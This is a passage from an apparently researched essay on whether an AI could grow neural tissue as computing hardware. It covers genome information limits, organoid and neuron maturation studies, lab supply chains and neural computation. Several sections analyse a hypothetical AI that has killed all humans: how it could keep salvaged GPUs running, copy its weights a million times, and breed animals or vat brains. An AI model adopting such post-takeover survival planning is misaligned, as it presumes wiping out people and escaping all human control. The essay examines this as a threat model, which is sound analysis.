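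The surviving neurons make too many synapses, nearly twice the adult number at the peak, and the brain removes the surplus through childhood and adolescence. Which synapses remain depends largely on activity. In models described in Stanford University's *Learning*, a simple rule, that neurons active at the same time strengthen their connections, turns inputs from light- and dark-sensitive cells of the eye into cells that respond to edges at particular angles. The page also describes an attempt to imitate this process on chips. Since metal wires cannot grow, the engineers gave their chip virtual connections that a model growth cone could reroute.

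Pruning by activity can repair large errors too. Each half of the brain first sends fibres to both sides of the spinal cord, and activity then eliminates most of the fibres that stay on the same side. If an injury damages one half of the brain early, the healthy half strengthens its same-side fibres, according to *Early Diagnostics and Early Intervention in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*. This repair depends on signals from an active body, so tissue in a vat would need a substitute for them.

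### The genome is too small to be a wiring diagram

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador worked out how far the genome falls short of a complete list of connections. DNA has four chemical letters, so each letter can carry two bits, and the human genome has about 3 billion letters:

3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes

To list the wiring, one would have to name the target of every connection. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 36.5 bits. With 10¹⁴ connections, the list comes to:

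10¹⁴ connections × 36.5 bits ≈ 3.65 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 450 terabytes

A list of every connection in the human brain would be some 600,000 times the size of the genome, and it would still omit the strength of each connection. Zador (2019) concludes in *A critique of pure learning* that the genome must instead specify rules for wiring up a brain. The list could fit in the genome only for very small brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next. A full list of its connections would take about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million.

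The figure 3.65 × 10¹⁵ is the length of a naive list of connections, which is a wasteful way to describe a brain. *Constructive connectomics* makes this point about the mouse brain, whose connections would fill roughly 10 terabytes if listed the same way. Such a list can represent any wiring pattern, including countless patterns that no growing brain could produce. A description that took account of how axons grow could be much shorter. *Lost in translation* uses a lower figure for the human brain, 10¹⁴ bits, which allows one bit per synapse and is still over 16,000 times the genome's capacity. It concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. The arithmetic alone doesn't establish that, because a short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce the same pattern every time, on a grid of any size.

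A brain wired as a grid could do little, but real genomes produce much more capable brains. Spiders hatch ready to hunt. Different species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity to pass on such abilities the "genomic bottleneck". He suspects that this limit helps, because rules compact enough to fit in the genome are likely to be general.

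*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment in which Zador and three colleagues tried to pass a skill through such a bottleneck. They started with an artificial network that recognises handwritten digits. It had about 600,000 weights and reached 98 per cent accuracy after ordinary training. A second network with only about 2,000 weights served as its genome. Every unit in the large network had a binary label, which stood in for the molecules on a neuron's surface. Given the labels of two units, the small network returned the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produced a complete large network.

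The team trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small one to the result, rebuilt the large one from the small one, and repeated the cycle. Rebuilt from a "genome" 322 times smaller than itself, the large network read digits with 94 per cent accuracy before any further training. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was 79 per cent. Shuffling the weights reduced it to 10 per cent, the same as guessing, so accuracy depended on the pattern of connections. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a network compressed 92-fold scored 76 per cent before further training, compared with 89 per cent after full training.

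A few hundredfold is far less than 600,000-fold, and Shuvaev and colleagues do not claim that their model realistically describes how neurons wire up. The head start was also limited. The rebuilt photograph network began with a higher score than a network trained from scratch, but it improved no faster with training. The digit network's head start slightly slowed its learning of a different task, sorting pictures of clothes. Still, the experiment shows that a small set of rules can encode a real skill.

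The experiment also shows where the rules come from. The small network was useful only because the team had repeatedly trained the large one and fed the results back. In animals, natural selection did the equivalent work, on what Zador estimates were quadrillions of individuals. Growing a brain from an existing genome uses the results of that search without repeating it. But the search selected for animals that survive, so much of what it found would be useless to a brain in a vat. The essay *the brain that builds itself* observes that a biological brain must handle breathing, eating and moving before it has finished developing.

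### Why the growth has to run

*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) explains why "blueprint", a common term for the genome, is misleading. No stretch of DNA corresponds to a part of the brain in the way that each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building. A blueprint also contains little information about how to build the thing, and allows for little of the variation that appears even between genetically identical animals raised in the same conditions.

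They prefer a comparison with a variational autoencoder, a kind of AI model that compresses pictures into short lists of numbers and learns to expand such lists into new pictures. After training on pictures of horses, it can produce pictures of horses that never existed. In this comparison, the genome is the short list and the growing embryo does the expanding. But the part of the AI model that expands the list already exists when the list arrives, while an embryo has to build its expanding machinery as it grows. The fertilised egg supplies the first version of that machinery, since DNA is chemically very inert. The egg's DNA also comes packed in proteins that leave some stretches accessible and others closed. A computer file of the human genome therefore lacks both the egg's machinery and this packaging.

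Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin who studies how fruit-fly brains wire up, makes a stronger claim in his book *The Self-Assembling Brain*. The information needed to start a brain's growth is small and a description of the result would be large, and he holds that the only way to get from one to the other is to let the brain grow. Active genes produce proteins, which change which genes become active next. TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021) quotes the book's description of this as "a continuous feedback process between the genome and its products". A step may be impossible until the one before it has happened, and may never be possible again. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), he compares the genome to a book in which reaching a particular page takes some 30 proteins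 that are very unlikely ever to be in a cell together.

Studying the genes one at a time may not help much. According to *Brain wiring with composite instructions*, a single factor need not be intuitively connected to the wiring it helps to produce. Hiesinger says that biologists have learned about individual genes much faster than they have come to understand how the genes make a brain.

This is a judgement about real genomes, not a proof. Some growth rules are easy to predict, like the rule for the grid, and a good enough computer simulation would also count as running the growth. In practice, people predict the outcome from precedent. A human egg in a healthy womb will very probably grow a human brain, and parents don't need a theory of development for that to happen. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to grow hardware, because the instructions already exist and work without anyone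 understanding them.

But precedent only covers brains like those that have already grown. A brain with twice the cortex, or without the parts that run a body, has no precedent, and on Hiesinger's view the only way to learn what a changed genome does is to grow the result and look. That is how researchers learned what Emx2 does, by studying mice without it. With a chip, an engineer can simulate a changed circuit before anyone makes it. (Hiesinger also argues that AI will need a growth process of its own to become humanlike, but the case for grown hardware doesn't depend on that.)

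### What the body supplies

Growing a brain requires an egg as well as food, water and oxygen. The egg is the most elaborate of these, though it is usually left off the list. It already contains packed DNA, membranes, enzymes, mitochondria to supply energy, and ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins. All of this came from an earlier living cell, which was itself part of an unbroken line of cells.

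The developing brain next needs a womb. The embryo builds part of its own life support, since some of its early cells form the fetal side of the placenta. The mother's body supplies oxygen, glucose, amino acids, hormones and antibodies, removes carbon dioxide and other waste, and keeps the temperature close to 37 °C. Her blood also delivers more specialised nutrients. *Docosahexaenoic and Arachidonic Acids as Neuroprotective Nutrients throughout the Life Cycle* discusses two fatty acids that a developing brain needs.

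Neurons also depend on other kinds of cell. According to *Physical biology of human brain development*, a new neuron cannot receive synapses at first, and may acquire the ability through contact with astrocytes, the brain's star-shaped support cells. Yu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Microglia regulate GABAergic neurogenesis in prenatal human brain through IGF1*, found that immune cells called microglia help to control the production of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons. Microglia enter the brain from outside rather than descending from neural progenitors, so a culture that begins with only those progenitors will not contain any. Blood vessels also have to grow along with the tissue. According to *Unraveling Neurodevelopment*, when a key gene fails in one type of cell, the surrounding chemistry changes and other types can go wrong too.

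After birth, the baby's own lungs, gut, liver, kidneys and immune system take over from the mother's, and its eyes, ears and limbs provide the activity that pruning depends on. Other people still have to feed and protect it for years. Their food depends on plants capturing sunlight and soil bacteria converting nitrogen from the air into a form that plants can use. Byrnes's raw materials, plants and oxygen, are realistic in this sense, but neurons can't use plants directly. Something has to digest the plants into glucose and amino acids and keep the concentrations of these nutrients in the blood within narrow limits.

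### What a laboratory has to replace

A laboratory that grows neurons in a dish buys most of what a mother's body would otherwise provide.

**Stem cells.** Most laboratories start with cells from an adult's skin or blood and reprogram them into stem cells, which can become almost any tissue. Unlike anything else on the list, stem cells make more of themselves. A line of them can multiply indefinitely, and a laboratory can freeze some as a reserve.

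**Culture medium** is the liquid the cells live in, an industrially made mixture of purified water, salts, glucose, amino acids and vitamins. Staff or machines have to replace it regularly because the dish has no kidneys to remove waste. Many older recipes also include serum from the blood of unborn calves.

Growth factors are proteins that prompt stem cells to become neurons and keep the neurons alive. An embryo makes its own, in the right place and at the right time, while a laboratory buys them from companies that produce them in engineered bacteria or animal cells, then purify and refrigerate them. Many laboratories also grow their cells on a gel of supporting proteins, and one of the most widely used gels comes from mouse tumours.

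Human cells grown in a dish need sterile equipment because they have no immune system to protect them and take about a day to double, while bacteria can double in well under an hour. One contaminated pipette can ruin months of work. Laboratories use sterile plastic flasks, air filters, antibiotics and incubators that control temperature and carbon dioxide, all of which are made in factories.

Only some of this equipment contains chips, and simpler devices could do much of what those chips do. In 1907, half a century before the first integrated circuit, the zoologist Ross Harrison watched nerve fibres grow from frog tissue that he kept alive in a drop of frog lymph. Keeping neurons alive therefore does not in principle require a chip factory. Without a body to supply the fluids, though, it does require a chemical and pharmaceutical industry, which an AI without people would have to run itself.

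### A factory that copies itself

The table compares a fab with the two ways of growing neural tissue.

| | Fab | Pregnancy | Laboratory culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity of inputs | Silicon with impurities of around one part in a billion | Ordinary food, refined by the mother's organs | Purified and sterile ingredients |
| Highest temperature | Over 1,400 °C, to melt silicon for the wafers | About 37 °C | About 37 °C for the cells, over 100 °C to sterilise equipment |
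| Suppliers | Thousands of firms | Parents and a food chain | Makers of chemicals, proteins, plastics and instruments |
| Can it copy itself? | No | Yes, over a generation | The cells can, but the equipment cannot |

Biology has a clear advantage in temperature, because enzymes carry out reactions at body heat that industry often drives with furnaces and high pressure. Its advantage in purity is partly an illusion, because the mother's body still has to do the refining. The number of suppliers depends on how one counts. A food chain involves a great many species, but nobody has to place orders with them. Each species also replaces itself, whereas none of the factories that supply a fab produces more factories.

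Some writers on AI take this ability to self-copy as a guide to what technology could achieve. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, describes algae as solar-powered factories a thousandth of a millimetre across that can double their numbers in less than a day. It compares ribosomes to a universal assembly line, because they can make any protein they receive instructions for, and it calls biology proof that extraordinary machines can exist. The description of algae is fair, but algae only make more algae. Getting from algae to a brain requires everything in between, including an animal that eats and has a womb.

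A brain cannot make another brain, and its neurons cannot divide. Stem cells can divide, but only while something feeds them. The smallest unit that can copy the whole process of brain growth is a breeding population of animals with food to eat. In that sense, growing a brain still requires a factory, made up of whole animals and the living world that feeds them, though this factory reproduces itself, runs on sunlight and needs no engineers.

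This matters for Byrnes's scenario, in which an AI has killed everyone and needs new hardware. No human mothers would be left. The AI could breed other animals and use their neural tissue, and Zador sees no evidence that the human brain works on principles that a mouse's brain lacks. But a mouse embryo grows only a mouse's brain, and it needs a mouse to grow in. To grow human tissue from frozen stem cells, the AI would need machines to replace the womb and an industry to make what goes into them. The cells would multiply by themselves, but robots would have to build and maintain everything else.

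## How long a brain takes to grow and to learn

Even with all that equipment, an AI growing a working brain would have to wait for cells to divide until there were enough neurons. The neurons would then have to mature, growing branches and synapses until they fired like adult neurons, and the brain would have to learn something useful. In a child, the maturing and the learning overlap for many years.

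### From conception to competence

Pregnancy lasts just under three weeks in a mouse, about five and a half months in a macaque monkey and nine months in a human. A human cortex has nearly all its neurons by birth, so nine months is a reasonable estimate of how long the tissue takes to grow.

Maturing takes far longer, and humans differ most from mice at this stage. Mouse embryos get through their earliest stages two to three times faster than human ones, but mouse neurons mature about ten times faster, according to *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation* (Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues, 2024). *Cell type-agnostic transcriptomic signatures enable uniform comparisons of neural maturation* (Venkatesan, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure from a different method. The team trained a statistical model on gene activity in 2.8 million cells from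 developing human brains, and it could estimate the cells' age from 462 genes with a typical error of 2.6 weeks. They then applied the method to mouse embryos, using only genes that both species share. By day 18, the mouse cells matched those of a human fetus at 21 weeks, and the team's estimates of the overall difference in speed ranged from eightfold to twelvefold.

The age at which a neuron counts as mature depends on what one measures. *A consensus atlas of human brain development defines cell type-specific maturation trajectories* combines data from 156 donors. It notes that earlier studies disagree about whether cells reach an adult-like state before or after birth. Synapses keep changing much later. *The Synaptic Clock* examines SYNGAP1, a gene that helps time when the receiving side of a synapse consolidates. The gene's shift to its mature form takes two to four weeks in rodents but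 continues until the age of 10 to 15 in humans.

A brain also needs time to learn. A mouse is weaned at three weeks and can reproduce by two months. A macaque is an adult at four or five years. Humans walk at about one, read at about six and can work as engineers in their early twenties. Faster-maturing neurons would not remove the need for this experience, since neurons can mature in a dish without any learning.

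### Why human neurons are slow even in a dish

Human neurons mature at a human pace even when they grow outside the body in a dish or inside a faster-growing animal. Ciceri and colleagues report that human cortical neurons transplanted into a mouse's brain take nine months to develop adult shapes and connections, while transplanted mouse neurons take four weeks. *Combined small-molecule treatment accelerates maturation of human pluripotent stem cell-derived neurons* (Hergenreder, Minotti and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar comparison in rats with a condition like Parkinson's disease. Grafts of mouse neurons helped the rats after four weeks, pig neurons after three months and human neurons after five. The host was a rat each time, so the difference must come from the neurons.

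Part of the reason is that basic processes run more slowly in human cells. Their proteins last about twice as long as a mouse's, and their cell cycle is longer, according to the review *Neurogenesis in primates versus rodents and the value of non-human primate models*. Another review, *Old enough to be a model*, adds that human cells have a slower metabolism and make protein more slowly, and that human stem cells take two to three times as long as a mouse's to turn into neurons. This slowness accounts for the modest gap in the early stages, but not for the tenfold gap in maturing.

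### Attempts to speed them up

Studies in 2023 and 2024 identified two further causes, both of which researchers could change. One is energy supply. Newborn neurons have only a few small mitochondria, which burn fuel with oxygen. Iwata, Casimir and colleagues (2023), in *Mitochondria metabolism sets the species-specific tempo of neuronal development*, found that mitochondria mature in three to four weeks in mouse neurons but take several months in human neurons. After two weeks, the mouse neurons could use oxygen at more than ten times the human rate. *Olduvai Domains Downregulate Mitochondrial Pathways to Promote Human Brain Evolution and Neoteny* offers a possible evolutionary reason. Olduvai domains are protein segments whose number rises with brain size across the primates, and they lower the amounts of several mitochondrial proteins. The paper only suggests that this slows maturation.

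Human neurons turn more of their fuel into lactate than mouse neurons do, and release it instead of burning it. Iwata and colleagues blocked the enzyme that makes lactate and added fatty acids as extra fuel. At 24 days old, the treated neurons were as large and branched as untreated ones at 58 days, but their synapses were still sparser than those of 13-day-old mouse neurons. The team also genetically altered some human neurons to burn more fuel and put them into newborn mice. Within four weeks, these neurons grew branches that normally take two to three months, though nobody tested whether they worked any better. When the researchers impaired the mitochondria of mouse neurons, the neurons grew more slowly, which is good evidence that mitochondria help control how fast neurons grow.

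The other cause is how a cell packages its DNA. Neurons normally form over many weeks, so a dish contains neurons of different ages. To avoid this, Ciceri and colleagues used a drug to turn a whole dish of progenitors into neurons between day 20 and day 25. They then followed the neurons to day 100 and saw a set of packaging genes become steadily less active. To test whether these genes had been slowing the neurons' maturation, the team disabled 21 candidates, one at a time. In 12 cases, the neurons soon showed stronger calcium signals, a sign of more mature electrical activity.

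The team also treated progenitor cells before any neurons had formed. It used a drug to block EZH2, a protein that helps package DNA, from day 12 to day 20, then washed the drug out. By day 35, the resulting neurons had the maturation-related gene activity of untreated neurons at day 50. They reached that stage in half the time or slightly less, counting from when they formed. The slow pace at which human neurons mature is therefore partly set before the neurons form.

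Hergenreder and colleagues tested 2,688 compounds on young human neurons without starting from a theory of what slows their maturation. They applied each compound for a week, removed it and waited another week before measuring, so that only lasting effects would count. From the results they developed a mixture of four drugs. Two change how the cell packages its DNA, and the other two let calcium into the neuron, much as electrical activity does. In recordings from 11 neurons in each group, over 90 per cent of the treated cells fired when stimulated, against fewer than 40 per cent of the untreated ones. But the treated neurons' resting voltage was still well short of normal, and they had not fully switched to the adult form of an important receptor. The mixture also helped pigment cells and insulin-producing cells to mature, so some of the same mechanisms may slow maturation in different tissues.

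*Microglia Mitochondria Support Neuronal Maturation via Metabolic and Transcriptional Reprogramming* describes a more recent experiment in which human neurons received mitochondria from microglia, the immune cells that simple cultures lack. Within a week, the neurons were getting substantially more of their energy by burning fuel with oxygen.

In the experiments that allow a comparison of ages, treated human neurons reached a given milestone two to three times sooner than untreated ones. Matching a mouse would require a speedup of about ten times. Combining treatments does not simply multiply the gains. Blocking a second packaging protein along with EZH2 brought little extra benefit, although the effects of Iwata's two treatments did add together. None of the teams produced fully adult human neurons.

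### Organoids that grew for years

Irene Faravelli, Noelia Antón-Bolaños and colleagues, in Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard, waited instead. They worked with brain organoids, small three-dimensional clumps of neural tissue grown from stem cells. Theirs were the size of a peppercorn and contained more than a million cells each, according to Harvard. NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026) reports that some survived for nearly six years. Their cells went through many stages of development at about the same times as a child's would, including some stages that normally follow birth. Chemical tags that build up on DNA with age also matched the organoids' actual ages. The team kept some of them for two more years after submitting its results, according to Scientific American.

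The tissue aged on schedule, but its neurons began to deteriorate at about one year, according to The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule*. The team grew a new set of organoids in a liquid with less glucose and a more natural balance of salts. These had more neurons and stronger activity at one year, and were still firing in bursts at two. Alysson Muotri, an organoid researcher who did not take part, told the magazine that waiting five years is impractical. He said the team should also have measured proteins, since gene activity isn't always a reliable guide to how much protein a cell makes.

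Other organoids appear to stop maturing much sooner. In the data that Venkatesan and colleagues analysed, cortical organoids developed normally for five to six months and then levelled off. Organoids transplanted into rat brains matured much further, to a stage matching the brain of a baby about nine months old. The conflict with the Harvard result may be smaller than it looks, because the two teams measured age differently and the liquid in the dish evidently has a large effect. The transplants suggest that a living brain provides something most dishes don't, perhaps a blood supply, that lets human neurons keep maturing. The earlier transplants show that it doesn't make them mature at a rodent's pace.

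In one of the Harvard experiments, the team mixed progenitors from nine-month-old organoids with progenitors from 15-day-old organoids. The older cells skipped the early steps and, in two weeks, produced cell types that normally appear at two months. This saved no time overall, since the older cells had already spent nine months in culture. The method might save time if a grower could multiply aged progenitors, freeze them and start every later batch from that stock, but the saving would be months out of a process that takes years.

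### What speed might cost

Arlotta asked The Transmitter whether faster development would produce "the same brain or a different brain with different features." Some evidence suggests it would be different. When Ciceri and colleagues blocked EZH2 in organoids, the organoids made slightly more of the neurons that form first and fewer upper-layer cortical neurons, and astrocytes appeared too early. In flat cultures, the treatment also switched on some genes that were not active in untreated neurons of either age. Hergenreder and colleagues warn that neurons made to mature faster might be abnormal, or resemble those of a faster-maturing species.

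Speeding up some cells more than others could be worse than speeding up all of them. Venkatesan and colleagues studied organoids with mutations linked to autism. After one month, those with a faulty ARID1B gene had precursors of inhibitory neurons that looked 2.4 weeks too old. A fault in another gene, SUV420H1, had a similar but smaller effect. SUV420H1, also called KMT5B, is one of the genes that Ciceri and colleagues disabled to make neurons mature faster. A change that usefully speeds up the maturing of one cell type in a dish can therefore be a defect in a developing brain.

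The slowness may even be useful. *RAI1 safeguards fidelity and tempo of human neurodevelopmental gene expression* repeats a common view that humans owe some of their capacity to learn to their long development. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that transplanted human neurons grow branches more slowly than chimpanzee neurons at first but end up with more complex ones. This fits the view, but a comparison between two species can't show that slow growth causes the complexity. Iwata and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by speeding up or slowing down the neurons' development and seeing how the brain's abilities change. Until someone does that, we can only guess whether a brain that matured in a third of the time could learn as much as an ordinary one. An AI with simpler needs could use mouse neurons, which take a month to mature.

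### Whether an AI could wait

Byrnes brought up brains in vats while discussing Cannell's essay on the brain's efficiency. Cannell objected that "they take too long to train". Grown brains would also lack the speed that Cannell considers silicon's whole advantage. Byrnes stood by the proposal and answered with the imagined dialogue about an AI that has killed everyone and runs on salvaged chips. Such an AI has no rivals, so it can spend decades on a project. Byrnes also conceded that brains needing ten years of training might well be irrelevant to other arguments.

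Both can be right because they address different situations. In a contest between two AIs, or between an AI and humanity, the side with chips could make vast numbers of copies of itself before the other side's brains learned to read. Cannell's objection is decisive in such a contest, but it has much less force when no competitors are left.

Byrnes's reply depends on the salvaged chips lasting until the brains are ready, which could take much longer than one childhood. The AI would first have to learn how to raise a brain in a vat. It could practise growing tissue on fast-breeding insects and test many variants of a human brain at the same time. But a fault that appears only in a brain's fifteenth year would take 15 years to find, so three rounds of trial and correction would take 45 years.

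The gap between AI Impacts' estimate that a chip lasts five to seven years and Byrnes's estimate of decades may come partly from confusing a chip's commercial life with its physical one. A data centre replaces a chip when a newer model does more work for the money, which can happen long before the old one breaks. Older and less powerful chips also remain useful. Fortune (2025) says that even the graphics processors in games consoles could do AI work, and cites a Yardeni Research report on networks that pool idle chips in homes, offices, universities and cryptocurrency-mining servers. Such a network can be slower than a data centre but keeps running when some of its machines fail, which would suit an AI whose hardware was gradually wearing out.

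None of this gives a measured lifespan for a chip that someone runs gently for 30 years. Companies have used GPUs for AI in large numbers only since the 2010s, so there has been no chance to find out. A simple model at least shows what depends on the answer. If half of the working chips fail every *h* years, the fraction left after *t* years is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

Suppose the AI starts with 100 million GPUs. The table treats AI Impacts' figure as a half-life of six years and Byrnes's as a half-life of 30 years.

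| Half-life | Working after 15 years | Working after 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 18 million | 550,000 |
| 30 years | 71 million | 35 million |

On the pessimistic line, 550,000 chips survive for 45 years. If one GPU can run a human-level mind, as Byrnes thinks likely, those chips can run 550,000 minds. If each mind needs 10,000 GPUs, they can run only 55, which would have to tend the vats, the power supply and each other. So the number of chips per mind matters at least as much as how long each chip lasts.

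In the model, chips fail at random. If most of them instead wear out at about the same age, the number of working chips will fall slowly for years and then sharply. An AI could guard against this by leaving many chips switched off, since heat and current do much of the damage. It would also have to maintain the fans, power supplies and storage drives, some of which deteriorate even when unused.

Having decades to spare would also help an AI make chips. With several hundred thousand working chips and 45 years, it could build the slow, simple electron-beam chip factories that Byrnes describes, and it could test a new chip within days of making it. A grown brain would be the better choice only if making chips, even slowly, turned out to be harder than growing and teaching tissue.

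### A million copies or a million brains

An AI model's knowledge is in its weights, and copying them is quick. Take a model with a trillion weights that each occupy one byte, for a total of one terabyte. A network link that carries 100 gigabits a second transfers 12.5 gigabytes a second, so one copy takes 80 seconds. If every machine that has received the weights then passes them on to another, the number of copies doubles each round. Twenty rounds make just over a million:

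2²⁰ = 1,048,576 copies

20 × 80 seconds = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

Congestion on a real network might stretch the copying to hours. A bigger constraint is that the machines have to exist already. At 288 gigabytes of memory per chip, each copy needs four chips, so a million separate copies need four million chips, or fewer if several copies share one set of weights. Being easy to copy doesn't help an AI that has run out of chips, which is the situation in which an AI would have a use for brains.

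If each brain needs 15 years of growth and teaching, a million brains raised in parallel would all be ready in 15 years, but no sooner. Present methods cannot keep the tissue alive that long. The Harvard organoids lasted about half as long at best, and their neurons faltered well before that.

Supplying food for a million brains would be manageable. At 100 grams of sugar a day each, they would use 100 tonnes a day, or about 550,000 tonnes over 15 years. Sugar beet can yield around ten tonnes of sugar per hectare each year, so the crop would need some 3,700 hectares, a square about six kilometres on a side. Whole bodies would eat about five times as much. The brains would also need amino acids, fats and vitamins, and machinery to turn these nutrients and the sugar into sterile fluid.

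Teaching is harder to provide. A brain awake for 16 hours a day accumulates nearly 88,000 hours of experience in 15 years. The AI could play the same recorded lessons to all million brains, but each would respond differently and need its own corrections. If each copy of the AI tutored 20 brains, the teaching would occupy 50,000 copies for 15 years, or 750,000 years of tutoring in all. If a trained brain then did as much work as one copy of the AI, the million brains would match that effort in nine months. With one tutor per brain, they would need 15 years to do as much work as the tutoring took. The AI would also need a million working copies of itself from the start, and with that many it would have little immediate need for the brains.

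The gap persists after training. When one copy of a model learns something new, the AI can send the updated weights to all the others in another half hour, while a million brains would each have to study it, unless it were possible to write knowledge directly into the tissue. Brains raised separately would have the advantage of not all sharing the same mistakes, unlike copies of a model.

Re-teaching is slow, but a population of trained brains could still grow. If every trained brain could teach 20 more, the total would multiply by 21 every 15 years. With enough vats and food, a thousand trained brains would become 21,000 after 15 years, 441,000 after 30 and more than nine million after 45. However, these would be new minds that the AI had taught, not copies of it.

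## Whether neural tissue can run arbitrary programs

An AI can copy itself onto a new chip within minutes because a chip runs whatever program its owner loads. In theory, a network of neurons can also run any program, but nobody knows how to load one into living neurons. Brains get their abilities by learning instead.

### What networks of neurons can compute

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proved that networks of simplified neurons can, in principle, run arbitrary programs. In their model, a neuron either fires or stays silent. It fires when impulses reach a fixed number of its excitatory synapses at about the same time, unless an impulse also reaches an inhibitory synapse. Each synapse adds a short delay, and the wiring never changes.

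Switches like this can serve as logic gates. A neuron that needs both of its two inputs to fire is an AND gate, and one that needs only one is an OR gate. A NOT gate is a neuron that another source keeps firing unless an inhibitory input silences it. McCulloch and Pitts showed how to build a network for more complicated conditions. Their example was an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin only for a moment feels hot. In their network, the neuron for "cold" fires if the cold receptor has been active for two steps in a row. The neuron for "hot" fires if the heat receptor is active, or if the cold receptor fires and then stops.

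With a tape to read from and write on, such a network can compute anything computable by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Without the tape, the network can compute only some of those things.

The proof starts with the desired behaviour and works out wiring that would produce it. It therefore shows that a suitable network exists for any program, but not that anyone could turn a given piece of tissue into that network. McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons change during learning. They showed that a fixed network with loops could imitate a changing one, but said they did not regard this as an explanation of learning.

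Some researchers who work with living networks doubt that Turing machines are a useful comparison. In *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say that the abilities of such networks come from learning and interaction, which traditional theories of computation do not cover. That may accurately describe how the networks work, but it doesn't show that they can compute anything a Turing machine can't, and it doesn't help anyone program them.

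### Following a program by hand

People are living neural networks that can run any program, given enough paper and patience, but only extremely slowly. In an imagined conversation in Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), someone asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer comes after about 30 seconds, or six seconds per column of digits, and is wrong by 100.

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this kind of calculation with the brain's total capacity in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

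10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times larger than the retina, and so estimated that matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. This is in the same range as the estimates based on synapses. But he put the speed of people working as general-purpose calculators at less than one instruction per second. Someone following a program by hand therefore achieves less than one part in 10¹⁴ of the brain's estimated computing speed.

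A person doing one arithmetic operation a second could not run a modern AI by hand. A language model that uses a trillion weights for each token performs about two trillion multiplications and additions per token, which would take that person about 63,000 years.

In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) explains the waste by comparing a clerk's work with the life that human brains evolved for. Our ancestors had to notice threats and opportunities around them. A clerk has to ignore the smell of the ink, the noise down the hall and family worries while handling a few symbols, and one wrong digit can spoil the result. Most of the brain's activity doesn't help with this, and the clerk has to suppress it.

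Training can put much more of the brain to work. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second. Since the two were nearly equal in skill, Moravec suggested that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's capacity to chess. This is a very rough guess, but a thirtieth is trillions of times more than one part in 10¹⁴. Kasparov reached that level through years of play that changed his brain, not by following a written chess program.

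Giving a brain its instructions through the senses is also slow. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that speech carries about 39 bits a second in 17 languages, and that people read at 28 to 45 bits a second. It also cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister that the senses take in about a billion bits a second while behaviour expresses only about ten, though other researchers dispute the lower figure. Reading out a trillion one-byte weights at 40 bits a second would take more than 6,000 years, and the listener would forget almost all of them. A direct electrical connection might help less than one would expect. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) suggests that a person may not form decisions fast enough to use the connection's full capacity.

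### Why nobody can write to the synapses

To use neural tissue as a chip, an AI would try to bypass the senses and set the synapses directly. A program can write or read any number in a chip's memory by its address, but synapses have no addresses. To strengthen one from outside, an experimenter has to make the neurons on both sides of it fire in the right pattern, and the same impulses reach many other synapses. The 2016 review *Neural Circuits on a Chip* reported that no technology could control a neuron's connections one synapse at a time. *Engineered biological neuronal networks as basic logic operators* (Küchler, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) still listed control over the number, strength and direction of connections as a challenge.

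The right connections also have to exist before anyone can adjust them. A unit in an artificial network can have positive weights to some units and negative weights to others, but a biological neuron usually either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. Copying one artificial unit may therefore take several neurons.

Experimenters also have far fewer electrodes than neurons. They usually work with a neural culture, which is a layer of living neurons in a dish. The culture sits on an electrode array, a chip with many small contacts that stimulate the neurons and record from them. Küchler's team used an array with 26,400 contacts in about 8 square millimetres. It can record from 1,020 contacts at once and has 32 independent sources of stimulation. The team put 70,000 cells on each array, or about 2,200 for each source of stimulation.

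Even a well-aimed signal often fails to get through. Küchler and colleagues studied small networks with two inputs and one output. After excluding networks that conveyed less than one bit, they found that each stimulus conveyed at most about 1.5 bits, which made it hard to tell more than two inputs apart.

A culture also changes between one stimulus and the next. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, write its response at time *t* as

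*v*ₜ = *b*(*u*ₜ; *θ*ₜ)

Here *u* is the stimulation, *v* is the recorded response, *b* is the process by which the tissue turns *u* into *v*, and *θ* is the state of the tissue. The weights that correspond to *θ* stay fixed in a chip running a finished model, but in a culture *θ* depends on past activity and drifts even without stimulation. Repeated stimulation can slow neurons' responses enough to turn an OR gate into an XOR gate, which fires when exactly one of its two inputs does.

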